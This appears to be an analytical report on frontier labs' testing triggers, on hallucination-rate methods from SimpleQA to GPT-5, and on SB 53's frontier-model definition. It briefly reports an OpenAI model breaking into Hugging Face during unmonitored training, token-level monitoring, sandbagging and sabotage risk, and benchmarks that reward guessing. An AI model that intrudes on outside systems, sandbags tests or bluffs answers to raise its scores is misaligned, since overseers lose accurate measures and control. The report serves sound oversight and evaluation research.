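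The announcement included a new trigger for monitoring, not for risk tests. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, or reward-based training, on a model "at Sol capability and above". Sol was then the company's flagship. The monitors sample every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

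That mistake also matters for the testing rule, because in both cases OpenAI has to predict what a model can do before deciding how closely to examine it. Here the prediction was wrong, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November, so the April 2025 version still seems to be its latest public rule on which models to test in full. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, and linked to the April 2025 version for the definition. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists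 no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

### Anthropic's move from a multiple to a calendar

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this version set capability levels and the safeguards each level required, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Deciding to test a model could therefore lead to a halt in its development.

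The early policy also set a three-month interval between evaluations, and Anthropic (2026) admits in its notes on the policy's first year that it finished one round three days late. It also admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because a shorter one could lead to rushed work.

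Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. As usually described, that generation of the policy required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. The threshold is usually given as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of further training and other improvements. Effective compute multiplies the amount of computation by the efficiency of the methods, so a company that doubled both would reach the fourfold threshold.

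This rule was more precise than OpenAI's, but an outsider could not have applied it without Anthropic's internal figures. The six-month limit was easier to follow, and it would catch gradual improvements that never added up to a fourfold jump if Anthropic counted the months from its last full assessment.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, whether or not anyone considers them frontier. The report must also cover internal models that Anthropic decides could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either by acting against their developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting or by automating research. For each model covered, Anthropic promises to publish evaluation results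 and describe the safeguards. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly". If Anthropic judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish an analysis.

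Comparing each new model with the last one analysed partly prevents a company from avoiding scrutiny by releasing a series of small improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has analysed a model that scores 100 and considers 12 points significant. It then releases models scoring 105, 110 and 115, and publishes no analysis of the first two. The third needs an analysis because it is 15 points above the last analysed model, even though it is only 5 points above its predecessor. But a short section on the relevant risks in a system card also counts as an analysis. If the first two models each had one, the third would be compared with the model scoring 110, and the 5-point gain would not trigger an analysis.

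Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". After the two approve a report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already create.

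### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The first edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also used numbers to set when models should be tested. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 edition dropped both figures. Google DeepMind instead intended to test its most powerful frontier models regularly, which left it to decide which models those were and how often to test them. The company has since revised the framework again.

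Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a large cyberattack or the spread of a biological weapon, and Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. OpenAI said the framework partly inspired its own criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. But the framework mainly covers what to look for in a model already under assessment, and the 2025 text had no compute multiple or test score that would trigger an assessment.

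xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, did contain numbers. They were limits on how a model may perform on particular benchmarks, for example how often it answers questions that it should refuse. Such a limit is useful once xAI has decided to test a model. It doesn't determine which models xAI has to test, or how much testing a cheaper version needs.

### A distilled model under each rule

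Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which keeps much of the larger model's ability at a lower running cost. Suppose a company distils a smaller model from its flagship, which it tested in full two months ago. The smaller model scores slightly lower than the flagship on every test the company has run on both.

Under OpenAI's framework, the result depends on how OpenAI rated the flagship. If it rated the flagship below the High threshold, then under a footnote to the scope section, models distilled from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. If the flagship reached the High threshold, the footnote doesn't apply. A slightly weaker model could plausibly be High too, so OpenAI has to decide whether the flagship's Safeguards Report also covers the new release. It probably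 does if customers use both models through the same service, with the same filters. If OpenAI planned to publish the cheap model's weights, users could run it without those filters, and the old report would no longer be enough.

OpenAI has handled similar cases by applying the flagship's rating to the cheaper models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and adapted the safeguards to each model. Terra and Luna may not be distilled from Sol, but they have the same commercial relation to it as the cheap model in the example has to its flagship. The card for GPT-5.1, an update to GPT-5, likewise refers readers to the original GPT-5 card for the assessment of severe risks and keeps the High rating for biological and chemical risk. Customers at least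 get a document and a cautious rating, even if OpenAI doesn't repeat every test.

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, as usually described, the cheap model would not need a comprehensive assessment, because it is less capable than the flagship and only two months have passed. The 2026 rule doesn't require a separate analysis at release either, but Anthropic must include the cheap model in its next Risk Report, even if it calls the model non-frontier.

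The public could wait about seven months for a Risk Report that covers the cheap model. Each report covers models deployed by a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released the model the day after the cutoff, it would miss that report, and the next one could be six months later. The coverage may also be thin. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings begins on page 17 and concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and one called "Model 2". The part on all other models is about a page long, starting on page 75.

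| Rule | Full testing of the cheap model at release? | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, flagship below High | Ordinarily no | Whether OpenAI suspects a significant gain in capability |
| OpenAI, April 2025, flagship at High | Left to judgement | Whether the flagship's safeguards fit the new release |
| Anthropic, May 2025, as usually described | No | The gain in effective compute and the time since the last full assessment |
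| Anthropic, July 2026 | No, but the next Risk Report must include it | The publication schedule |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No | The gain in effective compute and the months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Left to judgement | Whether it is among the "most powerful" models |
| Meta, February 2025, and xAI, August 2025 | Left to judgement | The company's own view of the model |

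None of these rules clearly requires full testing on the day of release. That is mostly reasonable, since the company has already tested a stronger model.

A model weaker than the flagship may still pose a greater risk. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and price can be one of those bottlenecks. An attacker might do more damage with a slightly weaker model at a tenth of the price. A distilled model may also copy the flagship's abilities better than its refusals, which a test of ability alone would not detect.

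If the cheap model scores only slightly lower on every test, that is weak evidence that it is less dangerous, because test results are only lower bounds on what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledged this for GPT-4.5. The company also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, as a risk it is studying.

### Should developers rely on judgement?

The main practical argument for judgement is the speed of releases. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it could now produce better models more often, and its tests had to keep up. Laboratory studies and expert red-teaming are slow and expensive, so a company that repeated them for every small update would have less time for the models that most need attention. Anthropic similarly suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that each release doesn't need its own.

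OpenAI also argued that advances in reasoning can lead to new capabilities with less training than before. Any trigger based on training compute can miss these gains, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3-mini showed.

Numerical rules may lead to some pointless tests, but they also make failures visible. In its first year under a numerical schedule, Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and could not measure the required margin. That seems to count against numerical rules, but outsiders know about the missed deadline because the rule was precise enough for Anthropic to break it and report by how much. A delay would be hard to establish under a rule that depends on words like "significantly" or "plausible".

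The main argument against letting a company judge whether its model needs full testing is that the company benefits from deciding it doesn't. Lighter testing saves money and time, and lowers the chance of an embarrassing result. The people who decide also work for the company that wants to release the model. This doesn't show that any particular decision was dishonest, but the rules rarely require a company to publish its reasons for leaving a model out.

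The reviewer ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the second version clearly better than the first but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on models that act against their developers' wishes. One complaint was that the sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework is not much of a commitment. The same criticism applies to the trigger, because "plausible" could mean a 1% or a 30% chance, and the number of models that need testing would depend heavily on which.

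A company can also narrow the trigger for full testing by removing risks from the list it tracks. OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2, saying it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. He accepted that many of the best answers to AI persuasion are societal, but thought OpenAI was still responsible. Persuasion was the one tracked area in which GPT-4.5 had led OpenAI's other models on some tests. Under version 2, a lead in persuasion would not trigger full testing, however large it was.

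Both companies have sometimes used a named model as the yardstick, which is less precise than a number but more definite than an open judgement. OpenAI's monitoring rule applies to models at Sol's level and above. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It made the promise because its assessments of whether a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research had become "more subjective than we would like". It published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on Opus 4.5 and its successors and question the company if a much stronger model arrives without a report, but they would still have to argue over whether the new model "clearly" exceeds Opus 4.5.

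In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. The proposal is about choosing developers, so a developer might still decide for itself which of its models need their own analysis.

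## How labs' hallucination rates were calculated, from SimpleQA to GPT-5

OpenAI published hallucination rates with its releases of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 and o4-mini in April, and GPT-5 in August. To calculate such a rate, a developer has to choose the questions, whether the model may search the web, and what to divide the number of false answers by. It also has to choose a grader, either a person or, more often, an AI model, to judge whether each answer is true. OpenAI did not always state these choices, and it changed some during the year. A newer model's lower rate can therefore be partly due to a different calculation.

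### SimpleQA, a public test

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released to the public. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time. For example, the answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. Human annotators wrote the questions and linked each answer to a supporting web page. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers dropped any question for which the two answers disagreed.

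SimpleQA's questions are hard on purpose. For each question, annotators looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A 60% hallucination rate on SimpleQA therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a chatbot's everyday answers are false.

ChatGPT grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even if the response also expresses uncertainty. The remaining responses, such as "I don't know", count as not attempted, which researchers also call abstention. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grade on two. They published the questions and the grading instructions, so anyone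 with access to a model can run the test on it.

Under these instructions, a vague answer can be less likely to be marked incorrect than a precise one. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A model that learned to make its guesses vaguer could lower its hallucination rate without answering more questions correctly.

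Some of the reference answers are also faulty. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8% of the answers exposed a real problem in the data, such as two reputable websites giving different dates. Wei and colleagues therefore put the test's error rate at about 3%, which would matter far more for a model that gets 4% of the questions wrong than for one that gets 40% wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google criticised the original test's incorrect labels, uneven spread of topics and repeated questions, and filtered it down to a cleaner set of 1,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on the new set.

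A model that can search the web will find many of the answers, so the browsing setting matters. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the SimpleQA results are labeled "no web". OpenAI didn't state the setting for its GPT-4.5 or o3 results, but browsing was probably off for those too. None of the models in the three 2025 releases got more than 62.5% of SimpleQA right, while OpenAI's later post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) mentions that some models get nearly 100%, presumably with search.

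Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that answers short questions accurately also writes accurate long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this with 600 queries, asking 16 models for the same facts both in isolation and as part of a complex request. The two sets of answers disagreed systematically. For example, a model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but fail to give the same date in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in the longer request, and correct or incorrect answers tended to come in runs. A good SimpleQA score is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy in the essays and reports that people ask chatbots to write.

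### PersonQA, an internal test

PersonQA is an OpenAI test that outsiders cannot run. Its questions ask for publicly available facts about people. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI described the test in one sentence and listed an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. The hallucination sections of the GPT-4.5 and o3 cards do not give the number of questions, the grader, the browsing setting or a sample question. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

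OpenAI also defined the hallucination rate loosely. In the o3 card, OpenAI (2025) described the rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated" and said that both SimpleQA and PersonQA measured accuracy on "attempted answers". A reader would naturally conclude that the company divided wrong answers by attempted answers.

For SimpleQA, that conclusion is wrong, at least in the GPT-5 card. The card lists a hallucination rate of 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. In the later post, OpenAI broke down the same result into 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstentions. These add up to 100%, so the 26% is a share of all questions, including those the model did not attempt. The o3 card uses the same two measures for SimpleQA and PersonQA, so OpenAI probably calculated the PersonQA rate this way too, but it does not appear to have confirmed this.

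### What to divide by

The choice of denominator can determine whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one. Suppose two models, A and B, each answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 70 | |
| Wrong | 25 | 20 | |
| Abstained | 25 | 10 | |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 25% | 20% | Down by a fifth |
| Wrong answers over attempts | 33% | 22% | Down by a third |
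| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | 50% | 67% | Up by a third |

All three percentages are calculated from the same answers. Dividing the number of false answers by all questions shows how often a user will receive a false answer. Dividing it by attempts shows how reliable the model's answers are when it gives one. Dividing it by the questions that the model did not answer correctly shows how often, in those cases, it gave a false answer instead of declining. Model B answers more questions correctly than model A, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it is more likely to give a false answer than to decline.

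A developer advertising model B could truthfully claim a 20% or a 33% reduction in hallucinations, while a critic could truthfully claim a 33% increase.

A model can lower its hallucination rate over all questions by refusing to answer. Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, abstained on 75.3% of SimpleQA questions and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o abstained on 1.0% and got 60.8% wrong. By this measure, Haiku hallucinated about a third as often as GPT-4o. But Haiku answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and nearly four in five of the answers it gave were false.

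Chance also affects the result. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary from one random set of questions to another. If a model's true rate is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a 30% rate on 100 questions, it is about 4.6 percentage points, so two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 21% to 39%. For the same rate on 4,326 questions, the size of SimpleQA, it is about 0.7 points.

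The difference between models A and B, 25% against 20% over all 100 questions, could easily be due to chance. If the two models had answered separate random sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.9 points. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, but how much depends on how often they fail on the same ones. Rates calculated from fewer questions are less precise, and model B's 67%, calculated from only 30, has a standard error of almost 9 points.

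### GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI briefly called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model". In the launch post, it reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 37.1% on SimpleQA, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o, 44% for o1 and 80.3% for o3-mini. Futurism wrote that GPT-4.5 was telling lies in more than a third of its answers. That proportion is about right for this test, because GPT-4.5 answered almost every question, but the annotators had chosen the questions for their difficulty.

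GPT-4.5 had a lower hallucination rate than o1 on SimpleQA because it answered more questions correctly (62.5% compared with 47%). When it didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. If OpenAI used the same denominator as in the GPT-5 system card, o1 abstained on about 9% of the questions, so GPT-4.5 abstained less often than o1.

The launch post gives GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 61.8%, one point higher than the 60.8% of wrong answers that Wei and colleagues reported in 2024. Both sources give the same accuracy, 38.2%, but Wei and colleagues listed the remaining 1.0% of questions as not attempted. OpenAI may have run the test again and found no abstentions, or it may have counted abstentions as hallucinations for this model. Counting them that way adds only one point for GPT-4o, but it would raise Claude 3 Haiku's rate from 20% to 95%.

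The PersonQA results come from two system cards published seven weeks apart. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are OpenAI's, and the other three are calculated from them, assuming the published rate is a share of all questions.

| Model and card | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong over attempts | Wrong over questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% | 72% |
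| o1, February 2025 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% | 86% |
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3, April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

The February card's results for GPT-4.5 and o1 are a real example of the problem in the worked example. The two models gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of all questions, 19% for GPT-4.5 and 20% for o1. Among only the questions each model attempted, GPT-4.5's share of wrong answers was clearly lower. But of the questions GPT-4.5 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 86% instead of declining, about twice o1's rate. OpenAI wrote in its summary that GPT-4.5 performed on par with or better than GPT-4o and "o1-mini", although the model in its table is o1.

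Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 19% is meaningfully lower than 20% without knowing the size of PersonQA. Distinguishing the two rates at the usual 95% level would take about 12,000 questions for each model, assuming separate random samples. OpenAI added that more work was needed to understand hallucinations, particularly in fields that its tests did not cover, such as chemistry.

In the April card, o3 and o4-mini had PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% and 48%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI had expected a higher rate from o4-mini, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It was less sure why the rate was higher for o3, which was supposed to be the stronger successor to o1. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and also more inaccurate ones, but that more research was needed to understand the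 cause.

The figures partly support this explanation. On the reading used in the table, o3 attempted 92 of every 100 questions and o1 attempted 63. If o3 had made mistakes on the same share of its attempts as o1, it would have given about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it gave 33. So attempting more questions explains a little under half of the increase, and the rest came from a higher error rate per attempt. That higher rate may also result from answering more, since the questions o1 declined were presumably harder. Compared with o1, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

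The hallucination rate rose less on SimpleQA, from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3, while accuracy rose from 47% to 49%. OpenAI called the effect on SimpleQA minor. The first version of the card did not include the SimpleQA results. The copy that Willison quoted on 21 April has only PersonQA, while the current version, still dated 16 April, has both tests. Adding SimpleQA gave readers a public test to compare with the internal one, and it also made o3 look less bad.

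Willison found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up* reported that o3 had hallucinated in response to 33% of questions. That reading is probably correct, although the card does not specify what the 33% is a percentage of.

The hallucination rates in the table's two o1 rows differ by more than those of GPT-4.5 and o1 did in February. In the February card, o1 had an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20%, but in the April card these were 47% and 16%. The April card said that OpenAI had used the latest versions of live models for comparison, so their results might "vary slightly" from those at launch. An eight-point fall in accuracy is more than slight, unless PersonQA is very small. The change also affects how bad o3 looks, because its hallucination rate was about double o1's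 April figure but only about 65% above the February one. Comparing GPT-4.5's 19% from the February card with o1's 16% from the April card would suggest that o1 hallucinated less, although GPT-4.5 had a slightly lower rate when OpenAI tested the two together.

### GPT-5 and real ChatGPT traffic

For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, OpenAI changed its main hallucination test from quiz questions to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web, as ChatGPT does by default. An AI grader, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors.

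A test that uses prompts from OpenAI users' conversations is closer to what users experience than SimpleQA is, because people rarely ask a chatbot who won an obscure prize in 2010. The replies are much harder to grade, because questions about someone's tax return or holiday plans don't come with reference answers as SimpleQA questions do. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test with the same prompts, because they don't have access to the conversations.

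GPT-5 is a system of several models. In the card, OpenAI calls the fast one gpt-5-main and the slower reasoning one gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI compared each with the model it replaced and reported results at two levels.

| Measure | gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with a minor or major error | 26% lower | 65% lower |
| Share of responses with at least one major error | 44% lower | 78% lower |

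The two rows differ in what they count and in how serious an error has to be to be included. The reductions may be larger at the response level because major errors fell more than minor ones, or because the remaining errors are concentrated in fewer responses.

Length affects claim-level and response-level hallucination rates differently. If one of a response's five claims is false, its claim-level rate is 20%. Adding five true claims lowers that rate to 10%, but the response still counts as containing an error. A model that writes longer answers can therefore lower its claim-level rate by adding easy facts, but each added claim is another chance for an error, which can raise its response-level rate.

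*OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a news article from launch day, mistakes the hallucination rate per claim for the rate per response. It gives absolute rates of 9.6% of claims for GPT-5 and 12.9% for GPT-4o, which fit the 26% reduction in the card, but then concludes that roughly one in ten *responses* from GPT-5 could contain hallucinations. If responses each made ten claims, and each claim had an independent 9.6% chance of being false, about 64% of responses would contain at least one error. Errors in real responses probably cluster, so the true share would be lower than that.

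OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5*, used the response-level figure. It reported that, with web search on, responses from GPT-5 were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those from GPT-4o. This is evidently the card's 44%, rounded up, but the post doesn't mention that the card's figure covers only *major* errors. Someone who read only the post would think that 45% fewer responses contained any error, which the card doesn't support. The claim-level reduction for the same two models, with minor errors included, was 26%.

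To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in it. That is plausible, because a person checking many claims may not look up every date. But OpenAI did not publish how often the grader was right and how often the people were, or say who decided.

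A disagreement on 25% of claims is also large compared with an error rate of around 10%. If the people had checked a random sample of GPT-4o's claims, the grader would have marked about 13 in every 100 as false, so at most 13 of the 25 disagreements could be claims that only the grader marked false. In at least 12, only the humans would have marked the claim false. This would be hard to reconcile with the grader usually being better than the humans at identifying errors. The sample probably contained more doubtful claims than ordinary traffic does, but OpenAI did not describe how it chose them.

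A flawed grader can understate an improvement as well as exaggerate it. Suppose the true error rates of an old and a new model are 10% and 5%, and the grader wrongly rejects another 5% of claims from each. The measured rates would be 15% and 10%, a reduction of a third instead of a half. It is more worrying if the grader treats the two models differently, for instance because it is more likely to accept a claim when the response cites a web page. A single agreement figure for all claims cannot rule this out.

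OpenAI also tested longer answers on public prompts from two research benchmarks. LongFact prompts call for detailed responses about objects and concepts, and FActScore prompts call for biographies. The grader, o3, listed the relevant factual claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, both with and without browsing. The company published its grading prompts, so outsiders have much more information for checking this test than the one on ChatGPT traffic. However, o3 graded its own answers as well as those of its successor. A model may miss its own mistakes when it checks itself, which would make o3 look more accurate and the improvement look smaller.

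The hallucination section of the GPT-5 card has no PersonQA result, but it does include SimpleQA results without web access. The last two columns are again calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong over attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
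| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 13% lower than o3's in relative terms, which OpenAI fairly called a "slight" improvement. The same system card shows relative reductions of 65% in false claims in ChatGPT traffic, 78% in responses with a major error, and more than 80% on public prompts that call for long answers. Web access can't explain the whole gap, because the reduction on the public prompts also held with browsing off. A more likely reason is that a model writing a long answer can leave out whatever it is unsure of, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, often an obscure one.

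The table also shows that a hallucination rate over all questions can be misleading. The smallest model listed, gpt-5-thinking-nano, has a lower rate than gpt-5-thinking, 31% against 40%. But it abstained on more than half of the questions, and 74% of the answers it gave were wrong.

The baselines had changed again. OpenAI listed o3's SimpleQA hallucination rate as 51% in April and 46% in August, and GPT-4o's as 61.8% in February and 52% in August. It again explained that it had tested the latest versions of the older models. In this case, the retesting made GPT-5's improvement look smaller. Its hallucination rate was 13% lower than o3's August figure, but would have been 22% lower than the April one.

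### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A month after GPT-5 launched, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that the usual way of scoring AI models encourages them to make things up. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

Part of the paper explains where false statements come from. The researchers compare producing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. They study base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have had no further training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would fail at this sorting. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether a statement about them is true unless it has seen the fact before.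 If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

Later training could in principle remove such errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think that the way tests are scored discourages this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits what it doesn't know.

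The researchers found that nine of the ten widely used tests they looked at score this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for expressing uncertainty, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They therefore doubt that adding a few more hallucination tests would help much, and want the main tests to change.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question include a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score from answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only then. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula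 gives 3.

The researchers acknowledge that penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Some American and Indian exams have used them, and Wei and colleagues had suggested one for SimpleQA. They noted that every model they tested would have scored below zero with a penalty of 9 points. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, so that a model can adapt to it and nobody has to agree on a single correct level of caution.

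Wei and colleagues also used a combined measure, the F-score, which averages the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts answered correctly. Kalai had pointed out to them that the F-score still encourages guessing. The paper's appendix shows that a model gains from answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the formula implies a lower break-even point of half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

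The ranking of o1 and o3 on PersonQA can depend on the scoring rule. o3 had higher accuracy, at 59% compared with 47% for o1. But if the published hallucination rates are shares of all questions, subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer would put o1 ahead, with 31 points per 100 questions compared with 26 for o3.

The proposal is limited because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and the many other ways to express doubt. Their framework counts a long answer as an error if it contains a single falsehood, though they suggest that considering degrees of error would be natural. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

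It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from scoring. The proof shows which strategy earns the most points, but not how strongly developers train their models to pursue it. The researchers' employer had just sharply reduced guessing in one line of models, even though the main tests still used the old scoring.

That case comes from OpenAI's post about the paper, which compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, with 24% right against 22%. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. In every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more, which resulted in 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

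Most of the reduction in errors came from answering less often. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had been wrong on the same share of its attempts as o4-mini, it would have got about 36% of all questions wrong, so abstention accounts for roughly 39 of the 49 percentage points. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, and a model that answered nothing would have beaten both by scoring zero. But neither model had been told of a penalty, and gpt-5-thinking-mini might have abstained more often if it had.

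## 2026: California and the EU give the label a legal meaning

When OpenAI decided in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, no California law defined the term. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has defined it since 1 January 2026. The law classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them, so a developer can't take a model out of the class by pointing to a better one. The European Union uses the same kind of test with a lower threshold. But developers rarely publish the figures that anyone else would need to apply either test. The first public complaints about OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 instead concerned the wording of safety policies that OpenAI had written itself.

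### What SB 53 counts

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the count as cumulative.

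A model built on top of a frontier model is therefore a frontier model too. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and uses a thousandth of that amount to adapt it for programming. The adapted version's total includes the original training, so it is still a frontier model, however small the change.

Distilled models are harder to classify because the definition doesn't mention them. On the most natural reading, only the operations used to train the small model count, not those used to train its teacher. A small model distilled from a flagship could then fall below the threshold.

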